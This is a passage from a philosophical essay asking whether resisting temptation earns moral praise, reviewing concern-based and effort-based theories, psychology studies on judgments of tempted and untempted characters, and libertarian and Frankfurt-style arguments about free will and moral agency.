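All three return the wallet. If praise is for effort, A earns the most and B and C earn none, which is odd when B cares more than twice as much as C. If praise is for concern, B earns the most and A and C earn the same amount. Arpaly's account is of this second kind, since it makes praise depend partly on the depth of the agent's moral concern. *Unifying Moral and Epistemic Praiseworthiness* similarly holds that people are praiseworthy for responses that show enough moral sensitivity.

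A and C have the same concern, but only A has faced a serious test. If C's temptation rose to 5, he would have to make an effort of more than 2, and the table doesn't show whether he would. Perhaps he is as good as A and has been lucky, or he might take the money the first time his rent is overdue.

The example also complicates the idea that difficulty is evidence of concern. Overcoming a strong temptation can be a sign of deep concern, but having to struggle against it suggests that the concern was not so deep. An observer who knows how strongly each finder was tempted, but can't see whether any of them struggled, learns more from A and B than from C. Their concern and effort together must exceed 5, whereas C's need only exceed 1. If the observer also sees that A struggled and B did not, the evidence about A and B differs. B needed no effort, so her concern alone must be greater than 5.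 A's concern is probably no greater than 5, because people don't usually struggle when they don't have to.

A fourth finder, D, is a problem for the concern theory. His concern is 3 and his temptation is 5, exactly like A's, but he makes no effort and keeps the wallet. If concern is all that matters, A and D deserve equal praise, even though only A made an effort for the owner. A concern theorist can reply that A's effort must itself have come from concern, so we should have given her a higher concern score. That may often be true. But people who care equally do sometimes differ in whether they make the effort, and the same person may make it one evening and not the next.

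### Acting and being willing to act

The disagreement about A and D is part of a wider one about whether people are responsible mainly for their attitudes or for their actions. According to *Attributionism*, people are fundamentally responsible only for their attitudes, and their actions matter because they reflect those attitudes. In *Attributionism and Degrees of Praiseworthiness*, Miller argues that this view can't explain how much praise some people deserve.

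His example is Desmond Doss, an American army medic in the Second World War who refused to touch a gun. When Japanese fire drove his battalion back down a cliff on Okinawa, Doss stayed at the top with the wounded. Over twelve hours he dragged them one at a time to the edge and lowered them to safety, and he is credited with saving seventy-five men.

Miller imagines a second Desmond, who was injured at a shipyard in Virginia and never joined the war. He would have done what the real Doss did on Okinawa, but attributionists can explain why he deserves less praise by pointing out that he never came to care about those particular soldiers. They have more trouble with a third Desmond, who climbs the cliff with his platoon, slips, and breaks his leg. He has the same attitudes as the real Doss, including the same willingness to risk his life, but he spends the battle in his tent. If praise depends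 only on attitudes, he deserves as much as the real Doss, who went back into the gunfire all day.

Attributionists may want to say that Doss earned some credit for each rescue. But, as Miller points out, he had the same good attitudes throughout, and more rescues didn't give him more attitudes to be praised for. Attributionists could instead accept that the two men deserve equal praise. Matthew Talbert, an attributionist, makes the corresponding claim about blame, arguing that a bomber pilot who missed the 1945 raid on Dresden through illness, but fully shared the attitudes of those who flew, would be as blameworthy as they were.

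The man with the broken leg seems to deserve less praise than Doss. Miller thinks either effort or sacrifice best explains the difference, and he includes the effort it took Doss to muster his courage. The lives Doss saved aren't the whole explanation, because he would still deserve most of the praise if the ropes had failed and all seventy-five men had died. But if he had felt no fear and never wanted to follow the others down, he would still have crawled under fire for twelve hours and risked his life for each man, and it is hard to see why he would deserve much less praise. The case therefore supports praise for hard work and sacrifice better than it supports praise for inner struggle.

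### Cultivating temptation

If a harder struggle earns more praise, it may seem that people who want to deserve praise should make themselves easier to tempt. Someone who finds a wallet could carry it past expensive shops for a week before returning it, or run up gambling debts so that honesty would be harder the next time she found money. Both plans are absurd, which looks like a reason to reject that premise.

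A harder struggle earns no extra praise when the difficulty is needless. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Praiseworthiness* (2019) describes a theory by Hannah Maslen and colleagues in which praise for a voluntary act depends on how much the agent sacrificed for her commitment, whether effort, time or other opportunities, how strong the commitment was, and how valuable the result is. An athlete who takes a painkiller needs less effort to get through a training session, but she may deserve more praise if the painkiller allows her to train for longer. A medical researcher who does all his calculations with pen and paper makes his vaccine harder to produce, but he deserves no more praise for the added difficulty.

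The week of window-shopping is like the pen and paper, but the gambler is harder to dismiss. By the time she finds a wallet, she really needs the money, and returning it may take all her willpower. Maslen and colleagues' approach of assessing commitment over time helps here. As Philosophical Disquisitions notes, typing the last full stop of a book takes almost no effort, but we judge the author by everything that led to it. If we judge the gambler the same way, we have to include her decision to make honesty harder for herself.

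A more general reply is that praise for an act differs from the worth of a character. Someone can deserve credit for dealing well with a weakness she would be better off without. Kant thought that obstacles could increase merit, but he still told people to work towards a will free of such obstacles.

A person who cultivates temptation also risks other people's property. If A raises her temptation from 5 to 7, her total of 6 is no longer enough, and the owner loses $200. Eugene Chislenko includes "volitional modesty", which limits how much strain a person exposes her will to, among the virtues of willpower. Anyone who borrows from gamblers to improve her moral record has too little of that virtue, and probably too little concern for the owner.

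The objection therefore fails, but the reply creates a problem for people who want struggle to be central to morality. If someone can deserve praise for resisting a temptation that she would be better without, then the credit claim doesn't support the agency claim. A being that is never tempted would miss some opportunities for praise but would still be fully a moral agent, just as a lifeguard on a quiet beach is still fully a lifeguard.

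### Ground or evidence

We might praise people for effort itself, or only for the concern it shows. In an interview on the Blog of the APA (2025), a philosopher proposes that people are fundamentally praiseworthy both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. In this view, they can also earn "extra credit" by deliberately acting on their praiseworthy concerns to do good.

A seems to deserve credit for making the effort that D failed to make, even if we already knew exactly how much she cared. Her act may also deserve more praise than C's, since she did more for the owner's sake than he had to. So effort can itself earn praise, if the agent makes it for a good reason.

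But this doesn't put A ahead of B. B also put her concern into practice, and she cared so much that she didn't have to force herself. Ranking her lower for that would penalise her for caring. The credit claim as worded is therefore false, since a harder struggle can result from weaker concern and earn no additional praise. The claim is more plausible when two people care equally and one struggles more because of bad luck rather than her own faults.

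The tempted finder may deserve more praise than a decent finder who felt no temptation only because he already had plenty of money. She doesn't deserve more than one who needed the $200 just as badly and felt no temptation because he kept thinking of the owner. The flawless finder can't earn praise for resisting temptation, but it can for its concern and for walking eleven miles in the sleet.

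## How people judge those who resist temptation

Philosophers who disagree about whether struggle earns praise often appeal to what people would naturally say about a case. Psychologists have asked people directly, some of them using a pair of characters much like the tempted finder and the decent finder. In some experiments most adults think better of the character who overcame a temptation, and in others most think better of the one who never felt it. Later studies explain only some of this disagreement.

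### A promise to tidy up

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom (2016) compared the judgments of children and adults in four studies in *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak*. The first included 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*. Participants heard about two children who each kept a promise to do a chore, such as tidying up toys. One found this hard because she also wanted to break her promise, while the other found it easy because nothing tempted her. When asked to give one of them a prize for "doing something good", 78% of the child participants chose the one who wasn't tempted, while 69% of the adults chose the one who had struggled.

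The later studies added stories about helping a sibling and lying to a parent, and included children up to the age of eight. Participants now said which character was "more good" instead of awarding a prize. The children still preferred the untempted character, and the adults still preferred the one who resisted temptation. Starmans and Bloom also asked about characters who did the wrong thing. Children under six again favoured the one who felt no conflict, but older children, like the adults, thought better of a wrongdoer who had struggled with the decision. So children seem to give wrongdoers some credit for a struggle at a younger age than they give it to people who do right.

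Starmans suggests that young children misbehave often but may seldom want to be good and bad at the same time, and that as they grow up they feel this conflict more often and come to appreciate the willpower it takes to resist temptation. When the paper came out, she and Bloom were planning to test this by giving children experiences of moral conflict. Even if she is right, it is unclear whether experience taught the adults something about virtue or only made them sympathetic to people like themselves.

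### Stealing, cheating and skipping dessert

Berman and Small (2018), in *Discipline and desire*, found that adults judge moral and non-moral virtues differently. People judge someone who skips dessert, a sensible but non-moral choice, by how much willpower he seems to have used, but they judge someone who stays faithful to a spouse by how pure his desires seem to be. In one moral scenario, two married men stay faithful, but one feels a strong desire to sleep with another woman and the other feels none. Participants thought the man who felt no desire was more virtuous. In non-moral scenarios, such as one about someone who has promised himself a trip to the gym and is tempted by pizza, they thought the tempted character was more virtuous.

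This contradicts Starmans and Bloom if breaking a promise to your parents is a moral matter. In *Most people do not “value the struggle”* (2024), McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues tried to find the source of the contradiction. Their paper opens with two women, Gabriella and Katy, who each find a wallet containing cash and the owner's ID card. Both return all the cash, but Gabriella wants to steal it and feels very conflicted, while Katy doesn't want to steal it and feels no conflict.

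Berman and Small had compared average ratings, which a few people with extreme opinions can shift even if most people lean the other way. To check whether this had happened, McManus and colleagues first repeated the experiment on two online platforms and also counted how many people held each view. Between 74% and 78% judged the tempted character less virtuous.

In their next study, as a harder test, they asked a separate group to invent scenarios in which someone who overcame an immoral temptation would be *more* virtuous than someone who never felt it, and built ten scenarios from the answers. After exclusions, 350 American adults read all ten. About half chose which character was "more good", as Starmans and Bloom's participants had. The others used Berman and Small's nine-point scale, on which the midpoint meant that the two were equally virtuous. Most people still favored the untempted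 character (72% on the first measure and 75% on the second). None of the scenarios led most people to prefer the tempted character, although the people who invented them had expected that they would.

These percentages show how many people leaned towards the untempted character, but not how far. On the nine-point scale, the average rating was 0.92 points from the middle, out of a possible four. Most participants apparently saw a small difference between two good people.

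A final study, with 225 American adults and twenty scenarios, varied who would suffer if the character gave in. In one scenario, two doctors are on different planes when a passenger begins to pass out, and each could avoid helping by lying about her profession. The passenger was a stranger for some participants and a close friend for others. Across all scenarios, 78% of people judged the tempted characters less virtuous when a stranger was at risk, and 81% when it was a friend or sibling. McManus and colleagues had also predicted that people would judge temptations to harm friends and siblings more severely. The averages differed by only a tenth of a point, and 39% of participants showed the whole predicted pattern, though no other pattern was more common.

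McManus and colleagues think that people infer a character's motives from her temptations. Gabriella has a motive to steal as well as a motive to be honest, and she might act on the motive to steal next time. This inference is sensible and resembles the argument that having to struggle is a sign of weaker concern. But McManus and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected Gabriella to do in future, so this explanation of why participants preferred Katy remains a guess.

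### Disliking the tempting thing

The scale can't explain the conflicting results, since McManus and colleagues got the same result with both scales. They suspected that the difference came from the stories. Starmans and Bloom's untempted girl, Emma, doesn't want to play with her friends because she doesn't like playing outside. Readers may find a child like that odd or less warm. They may also give her little credit because she had nothing to give up. In the wallet story, by contrast, readers aren't told that Katy dislikes money.

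Mazzuchi and colleagues tested this explanation and two others in *Temptation and Virtue* (2025). The paper was still an unpublished working paper in November 2025, so its results are provisional. They noted that Starmans and Bloom's characters were children while McManus and colleagues' were adults, and people may expect children to find good behaviour hard. They also argued that Starmans and Bloom's scenarios were not really moral ones in Berman and Small's sense.

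Their Study 2 varied the characters' age. After exclusions, 93 American adults read eight non-moral scenarios, such as one in which Mason and Ian have work to do but could watch football instead. The work was homework when the characters were children and a job application when they were adults. In each scenario, one character liked the distraction and the other disliked it, but both did the work. Participants rated how much moral praise each deserved, from 1 to 7. Tempted characters got 1.15 points more on average than untempted ones. Children got about half a point more than adults whether they were tempted or not, so age could not explain the disagreement.

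Study 3 used the same scenarios with 328 people, but half of them mentioned only whether the characters wanted the distraction at that moment, not whether they liked it. Tempted characters scored about 0.9 points higher than untempted ones when the untempted ones were described as disliking the distraction, and about 0.5 points higher when liking was not mentioned. The wording therefore affected the size of the gap but did not reverse it. Mazzuchi and colleagues think that a character who dislikes football loses credit because she seems to do her work by default, without having intended to choose it over something else. But they did not ask participants about intention, and people may instead have thought that she had given up less.

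Study 4 compared eight moral scenarios with eight non-moral ones, all with adult characters and no mention of dislikes. In the moral scenarios, the 310 participants gave the untempted characters 0.45 points more praise than the tempted ones. In the non-moral scenarios, they showed no significant difference overall, but those who read all the non-moral scenarios first tended to praise the tempted characters more. Participants who read the moral scenarios first, or read both kinds in a random mix, rated the tempted and untempted characters about equally in the non-moral scenarios.

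The table shows how many participants in Studies 2 to 4 praised each kind of character more than the other, on average.

| Study and condition | Untempted higher | Equal | Tempted higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, adult characters | 5 | 18 | 70 |
| Study 2, child characters | 7 | 12 | 74 |
| Study 3, untempted character dislikes the distraction | 60 | 60 | 208 |
| Study 3, no mention of likes or dislikes | 66 | 87 | 175 |
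| Study 4, moral scenarios, non-moral ones read first | 57 | 25 | 24 |
| Study 4, non-moral scenarios, read first | 23 | 24 | 59 |
| Study 4, moral scenarios, other orders | 103 | 60 | 41 |
| Study 4, non-moral scenarios, other orders | 46 | 91 | 67 |

In the moral scenarios of Mazzuchi and colleagues' Study 4, only about half the participants gave the untempted characters more praise, compared with 72% to 81% in McManus and colleagues' work. One reason may be that Mazzuchi and colleagues had participants rate each character separately, which makes it easy to give both the same number.

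Mazzuchi and colleagues conclude that Starmans and Bloom got their result mainly because their scenarios were non-moral. That conclusion seems premature, because breaking a promise and lying to a parent are ordinary examples of doing wrong, even if little is at stake. Low stakes can't explain the result either, because McManus and colleagues included minor wrongs, such as taking several slices of cake at a wedding when other guests might get none, and never found that most people preferred the tempted character.

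What the tempted character wants may matter more. A girl who would rather be outside with her friends wants something innocent, which is a problem only because she has made a promise. In the stories by McManus and colleagues, the desire itself is to do something wrong. Gabriella wants "to steal the cash", and the doctor on the plane wants to lie to get out of helping. People might have judged Gabriella more kindly if she had wanted the money for her daughter's winter coat and had been sorry that the only way to get it was to keep someone else's, but none of these experiments tested that version. This explanation is at best partial, because the story about lying to a parent may not fit it.

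### What people do, and how fast they do it

Most of these experiments compare only characters who do the right thing, which can make temptation look more important than it is. In Study 1 of the working paper, Mazzuchi and colleagues also varied whether the character did the right thing. They gave 141 American adults sixteen scenarios, each with one main character. In one, Mary is deciding whether to smoke at an asthmatic boy's birthday party. She either smokes or doesn't, and either feels very conflicted or doesn't. Participants rated how moral she was on a seven-point scale.

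Conflicted characters who chose badly scored 2.85 points lower than conflicted characters who chose well. Among characters who chose well, the conflicted ones scored only 0.13 points lower than the unconflicted ones, a difference that just missed the usual .05 cut-off for statistical significance (p = .056). Of the 141 participants, 133 rated conflicted characters higher for choosing well than for choosing badly. Only 69 rated unconflicted characters who chose well above conflicted characters who chose well, while 41 had the opposite preference and 31 rated them equally. Conflict slightly improved people's opinion of characters who chose badly, as it had for the adults in Starmans and Bloom's study.

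The small effect of conflict may be partly due to how Mazzuchi and colleagues described the unconflicted characters. They wrote that Mary "does not give it any thought". This could mean that she would never dream of smoking near the boy, or that his asthma never crossed her mind and she just didn't feel like a cigarette. She is like the decent finder on the first reading and the unreflective one on the second. If some participants read it each way, their ratings would partly cancel out. The participants also saw Mary on her own, as we usually meet people, with no tempted rival for comparison.

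People also judge character by how quickly someone decides. *How quick decisions illuminate moral character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) reports two experiments in which people thought especially well of characters who made a moral decision quickly and worse of those who made an immoral one quickly. In one comparison, described by McManus and colleagues, one character returned a lost wallet at once and another returned it after some deliberation. Participants thought less of the slow one, and Critcher and colleagues argue that deliberating suggests a readiness to consider keeping the wallet. *When Does a Defendant’s Impulsivity Exculpate vs. Incriminate?* (Critcher and Inbar, 2013) distinguishes rash wrongdoers, who decide extremely quickly, from those who act impulsively because they are emotional. People condemn wrongdoers more for being rash.

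How quickly someone returns a wallet is an unreliable sign of how sure they are of what is right. An onlooker who sees it returned instantly will probably assume the finder was certain, but someone who returned it without thinking would have been just as quick. Another finder might hesitate because he wasn't sure whether to take the wallet to the owner or to the police, and the onlooker would give him less credit than he deserved.

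Hesitation can even count in a person's favour. McManus and colleagues cite a study by Everett, Pizarro and Crockett in which participants thought better of people who made decisions based only on consequences when those people felt conflicted about them. This fits the case of the company owner who is distressed at having to dismiss some of her employees.

### Running after the owner

People seem much more willing to praise effort when it isn't spent resisting a bad desire. In an experiment by Bigman and Tamir (2016), which McManus and colleagues summarise, a man on a bus sees that a woman has dropped her wallet. In one version he hands it to her before she gets off. In the other she leaves so quickly that he has to get off and run after her. People judged the man who ran to be more moral and more deserving of a reward, because they inferred that doing the right thing mattered more to him.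 Berry and Lucas later replicated the effect.

A person can consistently admire the man who ran and prefer Katy to Gabriella. The man on the bus shows how much he will do for a stranger, but nothing suggests that he wanted her money, so his case supports the Difficulty Thesis but not the narrower credit claim.

Zhao and Kushnir (2022), in *When it's not easy to do the right thing*, tried to separate the two in children. They report testing 192 children aged four to nine in the abstract, but the two samples they describe add up to 184. They also tested 193 adults. In the first study, they adapted Starmans and Bloom's stories by leaving out the statement that the character also wanted to do the right thing. In the adapted stories, one girl wants to go out and play but helps her brother look for his ball, while another girl helps her brother when there is nothing else she wants to do. Participants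 said which girl should get a prize and which was nicer.

Adults picked the girl who gave something up 75% of the time, and children aged eight and nine did so 71% of the time. The six- and seven-year-olds were almost evenly divided, and the youngest chose her only 27% of the time. Starmans and Bloom had found that eight-year-olds still preferred the untempted character, so the explicit mention of an inner conflict in their study may have put the older children off. When children chose the girl who gave something up, about half of their explanations mentioned her sacrifice and only 2% mentioned an inner conflict.

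The second study added stories in which doing right took physical effort, such as climbing the stairs for the ball instead of looking behind the sofa. Six- and seven-year-olds chose the character who climbed the stairs 70% of the time, but chose the one who gave up a pleasure only 53% of the time, no better than chance. Four- and five-year-olds preferred the character for whom doing right was easy in both kinds of story. Zhao and Kushnir suggest that these younger children may take ease as a sign of ability, as they do when someone finds a puzzle easy.

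Participants also rated how much each character wanted to do the right thing. In the first study, the girl who gave up her game averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the other girl averaged 1.57. The adults and older children still gave the prize to the girl who gave up her game. This is a problem for the view that people praise effort only as a sign of concern, since they apparently praised the girl they thought less eager to do right.

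But "wanting to do the right thing" can mean caring about it or feeling like doing it. A girl who leaves her game to help her brother may care a great deal about him without feeling like helping. If participants thought the question meant feeling like it, they weren't rating how much she cared. Adults' ratings no longer differed when the obstacle was a flight of stairs, which fits this reading, because having to climb stairs is little evidence of what someone would rather be doing.

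### Brought up to be a racist

Doing right can also be hard because a person has grown up with false moral beliefs. In *Huck vs. JoJo* (2014), David Faraci and David Shoemaker tested how people judge someone in roughly Huckleberry Finn's position. Each of 336 participants read one of four short stories about a white man called Tom. In all four, Tom is a proud racist who believes he has a moral obligation to humiliate people who aren't white. He moves to a new town at 25 and sees a black man who has tripped and fallen.

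The stories differ in Tom's upbringing and in what he does next. In two of them he grew up in New Orleans, where he learned to respect everyone equally, and chose racism as an adult. In the other two he grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, where he learned the racist beliefs he still holds. He either spits on the man or goes against his beliefs and helps him up. Participants rated blame for spitting and praise for helping, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

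| Upbringing | Blame for spitting | Praise for helping |
|---|---|---|
| Taught to respect everyone | 6.68 | 4.28 |
| Taught racism | 5.40 | 5.40 |

The bad upbringing reduced blame and increased praise. One might have expected it to reduce both, since a man who doesn't know that his racism is wrong also doesn't know that he does right by going against it. Faraci and Shoemaker propose that people blame the Tom from the island less when he fails to see what he ought to do, and praise him more when he sees it, because seeing it is harder for him. They compare him to someone who has always heard that an ambiguous drawing shows a duck. If that person quickly sees that it can also be a rabbit, he has overcome more than someone who grew up knowing both.

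They stress that the difficulty is in perceiving a moral reason, not in resisting a desire, and they take no position on whether resisting desires works the same way. Nothing in the story suggests that Tom has to fight an urge to spit, so the result gives little support to the credit claim.

Faraci and Shoemaker's explanation is also open to doubt, because they never asked participants how hard Tom found it to help. They argue that Tom's racism can't explain why people praised the New Orleans version less, since both Toms are racists. But the New Orleans Tom became a racist after learning better, and people may think worse of him for that and so praise him less. Still, the result supports Arpaly on the main point about Huck, because people gave Tom a good deal of credit for acting against his own moral convictions.

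### What a majority can settle

These experiments matter to philosophical arguments that depend on what people ordinarily think. Susan Wolf, for example, described JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to share his father's values and has people tortured on a whim. She claimed that, given his upbringing, our natural reaction is that he isn't responsible. But participants in an earlier study by Faraci and Shoemaker gave JoJo an average blame rating of 5 out of 7. Wolf could still be right that JoJo isn't responsible, but she would need a different argument.

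A defender of the credit claim likewise can't say that everyone honours the person who had to fight a temptation, because most people don't when the temptation is to steal or cheat. An Aristotelian can't claim universal agreement either, because adults often prefer the person who struggled when the desire was innocent, and in every study a sizeable minority disagreed with the majority or saw no difference. These findings are less of a problem for defenders of the Difficulty Thesis, since their best examples involve snowstorms and sacrifices, and people do seem to give credit for facing the one or making the other.

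Such results alone don't show who deserves more praise. "Which of them is more virtuous?" sounds like a question about character, so someone could answer "Katy" and still think that Gabriella earned more credit for what she did that day. Mazzuchi and colleagues found a sign of this in Study 4. In the non-moral scenarios, participants praised the two characters about equally on average, but leaned slightly towards the untempted one when asked which had acted more morally.

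Some influences on people's answers also have nothing to do with what anyone deserves. Mason deserves the same credit for turning off the football whether or not the reader has just finished a story about theft. If people answer differently after reading the stories in a different order, at least some of their answers are wrong or too uncertain to rely on. The difference between children and adults doesn't show who is right either, because people can outgrow true beliefs as well as false ones. We would need to know why they change their minds and whether the reason is a good one.

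The participants were also nearly all Americans, and the stories told them exactly what each character felt. McManus and colleagues point out that we usually have to guess this from behaviour. They imagine one man who is invited to his ex-girlfriend's flat, takes a taxi there, paces outside and goes home to his partner, and another who turns the invitation down at once. They add that people may be more forgiving about their own temptations than about other people's, because they can blame their own on the situation. A man who admires hard-won innocence may therefore be thinking partly of himself.

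The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether a being that never struggles can be a moral agent. Katy doesn't want the money on this walk, but the story leaves open that she might want it in a bad month. No participant judged a character who could never be tempted. Mazzuchi and colleagues come closest to the question when they discuss technology that improves people's moral behaviour. They suggest that if people give less credit to characters who do right by default, they may also look down on those who do right with such help. They didn't test this, and giving someone less credit would not amount to excluding them from morality.

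The participants were also not asked whether Katy was a moral agent. The question would have been strange, because most of them had just said she was the more virtuous of the two, and they could hardly have thought that without already seeing her as someone whose conduct they could judge.

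## Freedom, inner conflict and agents who cannot do wrong

The strongest argument for the agency claim is about freedom, and has little to do with admiration for people who resist temptation. On this argument, a moral agent must have free will, and people exercise free will only when they could really choose either option, which requires a conflict between duty and desire. The flawless finder is never tempted to keep a wallet. It would therefore never exercise free will, and would be no more a moral agent than a river that happens to carry the wallet back to its owner.

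Most philosophers who argue like this are *libertarians*, in a sense unrelated to politics. Libertarians believe that people have free will but would not have it if *determinism* were true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature left only one possible future.

### The effort to oppose a strong desire

Campbell (1957), in *Has the Self “Free Will”?*, asks what kind of freedom people assume when they praise or blame someone after careful thought. He finds that they assume the person was the sole author of the choice and could have chosen otherwise. It isn't enough that the person would have acted otherwise if he had chosen to. A liar could have told the truth if he had chosen to, but we would still want to know whether he could have made that choice.

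Sole authorship is a hard condition to satisfy, because heredity and upbringing influence nearly everything people choose. Campbell looks for an exception in the way people make allowances. When they judge a man leniently because of his terrible childhood, they suppose he has stronger temptations than his neighbours and needs more effort to behave equally well. If he makes as much effort as a luckier man, he deserves as much praise, even if he behaves worse. So people treat the effort as his own contribution and the rest as luck.

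Campbell then argues that nothing outside the self determines whether someone makes this effort. A person's strongest desire expresses his character as he has formed it so far. When duty conflicts with that desire, he has to decide whether to resist it. Campbell thinks it obvious that a person's character can't determine whether he will oppose that character. While deciding, the person can't help believing that he could choose either option.

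Campbell concedes that such conflict is "a comparatively rare phenomenon" for most people. The rest of the time, character determines what they do. He welcomes this because it explains why we can predict that a friend who loves dogs won't kick the mongrel yapping at his heels. Even in a conflict, we can reasonably guess what someone will do. A chronic drinker needs a much greater effort than a moderate one to refuse another glass, so he is less likely to make it.

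On this view the tempted finder exercises free will all the way to the owner's door, while the decent finder exercises none that day. The decent finder might still deserve praise, but Campbell says that when someone's settled character leaves him no alternative, any praise properly belongs to the earlier acts that formed that character. A man who had spent years breaking a habit of going through coat pockets could deserve praise on this basis, but a man with an easy temper from birth could not. Neither could a being whose own nature necessitated everything it did, as some philosophers have supposed of God's creation of the world.

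The weak point in Campbell's argument is his claim that a person's character can't determine whether she resists it. Character includes more than a person's strongest desire. Someone who finds money on the pavement may want to keep it more than she wants anything else at that moment, but she may resist because of her long habit of honesty, which is also part of her character. Campbell admits that her certainty that she could choose either way might be a delusion. He replies that determinists should explain this certainty, which is fair, but the lack of an explanation wouldn't show that she is free.

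### Answering the telephone

Peter van Inwagen reached a similar conclusion in a 1989 article by logic rather than by introspection. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *When the Will Is Free*, set out his reasoning and reply to it. It depends on a rule he called Beta. Let N*p* mean that *p* is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. The rule is:

From N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*), infer N*q*.

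Van Inwagen had used Beta to argue that determinism would leave people no choices. He argued that nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, nobody has a choice about the fact that these together lead to what people do today, so nobody has a choice about what they do today. In the 1989 article, he used a version of the rule that covers one person at one moment. He applied it to ordinary life and argued that people would have few choices even if determinism were false. One of his examples is a man called Nightingale, who is longing for a telephone call when the phone rings.

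1. Nightingale has no choice now about the fact that he badly wants to answer the phone and has no wish not to.
2. He has no choice about the fact that, if that is his state of mind, he will answer it.
3. So he has no choice about answering it.

Van Inwagen argued in the same way about acts that a person finds morally indefensible, and about acts people do without reflection because they are obviously the thing to do. In his view, this leaves three kinds of occasion on which people can do otherwise: when they choose between indistinguishable options, like the donkey between two equal piles of hay; when duty or a general policy conflicts with desire; and when they choose between values that no common scale can measure. He concluded that people are "rarely, if ever" able to do anything other than what they do.

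Fischer and Ravizza dispute the second step. They accept that Nightingale can't let the phone ring without some desire to do so, but he may well be able to acquire that desire. He might start worrying about free will and let the phone ring five times to prove that he can. If he could have formed that desire, tried to act on it and succeeded, he was able not to answer. They say the same about indefensible acts. People sometimes choose what they think indefensible. Augustine stole pears as a boy and later decided that he had loved only the thieving, and Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov kills an old pawnbroker largely to find out whether he dares. Some acts are still beyond a given person, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett said torturing the innocent for a small sum was beyond him.

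This reply seems right about ordinary people, and it restores the decent finder's ability to keep the wallet. It doesn't do the same for the flawless finder, which couldn't form a desire to steal for any reason. But the flawless finder can still face one kind of conflict on van Inwagen's list, a conflict between values with no common scale. Suppose it can spend the afternoon tracing the owner or sitting with a dying neighbour, and neither is the better choice. It cares about both people and has to disappoint one, though neither option is wrong. So even if van Inwagen's argument works, it shows at most that free will requires conflict, not that one side of the conflict has to be a temptation.

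### A meeting and an assault

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, gives inner conflict a smaller role. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being assaulted in an alley. She feels morally obliged to stop and get help, but she is ambitious and feels she can't miss the meeting. She has to make an effort to overcome the temptation to walk on. Kane calls such choices *self-forming actions* because people shape the sort of person they become by making them.

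He thinks people need such choices because of a condition he calls *ultimate responsibility*. If a woman's character and motives fully explain what she does, she is ultimately responsible for it only if she is partly responsible, through earlier choices, for having that character and those motives. But her earlier character may explain the earlier choices too. To avoid going back forever, some choices in her life must have had no sufficient cause. Kane therefore distinguishes free acts of three kinds:

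- acts that people do voluntarily and for reasons, without coercion, which are possible even if determinism is true;
- acts that come from a will they helped to form, which their character may determine and which they may be unable to avoid;
- self-forming acts, which nothing determines and by which they form that will.

A businesswoman who stops to help victims often enough may become someone who couldn't walk past one. If she stops without a struggle at fifty, her act would come from a character she formed through earlier choices, and Kane would call it free and fully hers as long as she had struggled at some time in the past.

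Kane answers the objection that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck with cases in which chance might have spoiled an attempt but did not. A man quarrelling with his wife swings his arm at her favourite glass table, and random events in his nerves leave it open whether he will hit it hard enough to break it. If the table breaks, "Chance did it, not me" is a poor excuse. Similarly, someone who solves a mathematical problem despite random noise in her brain has still solved it. Kane suggests that in the businesswoman's case the noise comes from her own opposing desire. He imagines two networks of neurons, one for each motive, which interfere with each other. Whichever motive wins, she succeeds in doing something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts.

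The husband, however, is trying to do only one thing, whereas the businesswoman has to be trying both to stop and to walk on, which is an odd way to describe someone making up her mind. And suppose two businesswomen are mentally and physically identical until one stops and the other walks on. Each acts for her own reasons, as Kane says, so each choice is her own. But nothing about either woman explains why she chose better or worse than the other. It is hard to see why the woman who stopped should deserve more praise for her character from then on, when her choice could as easily have gone the other way.

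Kane also doesn't share Campbell's trust in introspection. He allows that someone may think she is making a self-forming choice when she is not.

Kane describes self-forming choices as ones in which people are torn between competing ideas of what to do or become. The flawless finder could be torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a cellist, and it could form much of itself through such choices. It couldn't form its honesty this way, because it never had a dishonest alternative. On Kane's theory, then, its good conduct would be voluntary and reasonable, but it would not have made itself good, which is the most serious objection libertarians can raise against it.

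### Black and Jones

The libertarian arguments assume that people are responsible for what they do only if, at some point, they could have done otherwise. The simplest form of this assumption is the *principle of alternative possibilities*, which holds that a person is responsible for an act only if she could have avoided it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) introduces the principle through familiar excuses people use to try to escape blame, such as "I couldn't help it" and "I had no choice".

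Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues that the principle of alternate possibilities is false. He begins with Jones, who decides to do something and is then threatened with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones may be so stubborn that the threat makes no difference to him. He may panic, forget his decision and act from fear alone, in which case he isn't responsible. Or the threat may be enough to make him do it, although he acts purely on his earlier decision. In that case he seems as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

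An objector may say that this Jones could still have defied the threat and suffered the consequences. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to act in a certain way but would rather not interfere. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide differently, he will use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide as Black wants. Jones decides that way on his own, so Black does nothing. Although Jones could not have done otherwise, Frankfurt thinks it would be quite unreasonable to excuse him for that reason, or to "withhold the praise" he would otherwise earn.

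Suppose Black wants a lost wallet returned, and waits in his car with a potion that would make the finder return it if she decided to keep it. She is tempted, but she talks herself out of keeping it and hands it over, so Black never uses the potion. It would be strange to thank her less after learning that he was there.

One common answer, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom" response, is that Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as the facial twitch Frankfurt suggests in a footnote. Jones could have given the other sign, so he had an alternative of a sort. But the ability to twitch is too trivial to be the basis of responsibility. The tempted finder earned her credit by deciding to give back $200, and being able to twitch instead adds nothing to that credit.

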